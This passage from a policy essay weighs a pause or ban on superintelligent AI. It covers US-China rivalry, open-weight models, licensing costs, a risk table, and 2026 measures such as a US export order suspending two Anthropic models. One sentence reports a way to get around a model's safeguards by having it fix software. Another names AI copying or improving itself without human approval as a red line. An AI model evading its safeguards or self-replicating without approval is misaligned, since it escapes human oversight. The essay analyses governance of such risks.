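Amodei wants a coordinated slowdown, but he also wants the United States to extend its lead over China, partly by restricting exports of AI chips. Hagendorff sees this as a contradiction between a joint slowdown and an arms race. The restrictions give the United States more room to slow down without falling behind, but they also give China a reason to suspect that a pause is another way of keeping it behind. China would be unlikely to admit inspectors if it suspected this.

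Supporters of a prohibition reply that China has no more interest than anyone else in a machine nobody can control. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the October statement, makes this case in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states for a worldwide prohibition. If every government shared his view of the danger, they would be in an assurance game, where reliable checks would be enough to keep them from racing. But a government that thought the danger exaggerated would still want to win the race. Scientists have found some common ground. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, which Russell helped to convene, leading Chinese and Western researchers agreed on a list of red lines, though they could not bind their governments. The first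 red line was AI copying or improving itself without human approval.

Models with downloadable weights limit what any agreement could achieve. The best of them are Chinese and only some months behind the best closed models, so a pause that bound American companies alone would lose much of its effect within a year. Even if China joined, nobody could recall the copies people already have, and anyone with enough chips could go on training them. So a pause would start from the most capable model already released, and each new release would raise that starting point. If governments are going to pause at all, this is a reason to do it early, because a pause would work less well if they waited for clearer evidence.

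### Who would pay for it

A licensing scheme tends to favour large companies. If an application cost $50 million, it would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its July rate, but it would put most start-ups out of business. Hagendorff and colleagues' statements appeared with a reminder that AI companies have an interest in marketing their models, and in avoiding blame for incidents by warning of them in advance. Governments could exempt small developers by licensing only the largest training runs. Most start-ups could then keep working, but they could not challenge the leaders at the frontier.

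A pause could erode the leading company's advantage. If nobody may go beyond a certain level, its competitors can catch up and sell much the same product for less. This makes it harder to explain a leader's support for a full pause as self-interest. It may also help explain why Anthropic's proposals involve limits on speed rather than a full pause.

A pause would also delay the benefits of advanced AI. Suppose it would save a million lives a year, and a pause delayed it by ten years. Ten million people would die as a result, or about 0.12 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive. On a count of expected deaths alone, the pause would be worth it if it reduced the total risk of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points.

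| Estimate of the total risk | Share of that risk the pause must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% (Hubinger's minimum) | 1.2% |
| 5% (median AI researcher) | 2.4% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters in 2022) | 32% |
| 0.12% (the sceptical group) | More than all of it |

A pause is worth having for anyone near the top of the table even if it helps only a little, but not for anyone near the bottom. The figure of a million lives is invented, and the real loss from a pause would be smaller if specialised AI could deliver most of the benefits, as Russell expects. That is less certain now that GPT-5, a general model, has designed the experiments that made a protein 40 per cent cheaper.

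Chip factories would also keep running. If the world's computing power doubled every year during a ten-year pause, developers would have about 1,000 times as much when it ended, and capabilities could jump. This is a good argument against a pause with a fixed end date. It is weaker against Russell's version, which ends only when researchers know how to build such systems safely, but governments would still be wise to lift the limits in stages.

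### What governments have done in 2026

No government measure so far would pass Russell's test. The most forceful came on 12 June, when the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order was an export control, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees because American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, and did so the same day.

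Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had uncovered only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It supported a legal power to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. It objected that the standard behind this order would stop all frontier developers from releasing anything new. Russell's standard of proof would have much the same result.

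The order lasted 18 days. Fortune (2026) reported in late June that Anthropic had won approval to restore some access to Mythos 5, and DW, the German broadcaster, reported that a small group of American cybersecurity firms received it first. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed an export licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, among other things. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

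The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in American use of export controls on frontier models. The order showed that AI companies are within a government's reach, and that a leading model can be taken off the market in a day without a new law. But it concerned who could use the models, and officials were worried about people misusing them. It did not stop Anthropic from training their successors, and by November the company had released Fable 5.2. Obeying the order would not have helped a company learn what goals its models were pursuing.

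The European Union has delayed part of its broad AI law. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties include risk management and human oversight for AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices. They would do little about loss of control even if they applied today, because they depend on what people use a system for. The Act's separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, address Russell's concern more directly. They require developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks. But the Act sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer can comply fully and still leave a danger far above Russell's limit.

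On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Browne points out that Britain's AI Security Institute still tests companies' models only when the companies agree. Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should wait until countries have settled the principles.

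That order has some merit. The United States and China both belong to the G20. According to Faggella's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, Russell has suggested that international coordination might begin with principles everyone accepts before moving to harder problems. The compact's aim is also closer to Russell's than that of any other government measure this year. But it would pass his test only if countries agreed on what a developer must prove before training a more capable system, and who may stop a developer that can't prove it.
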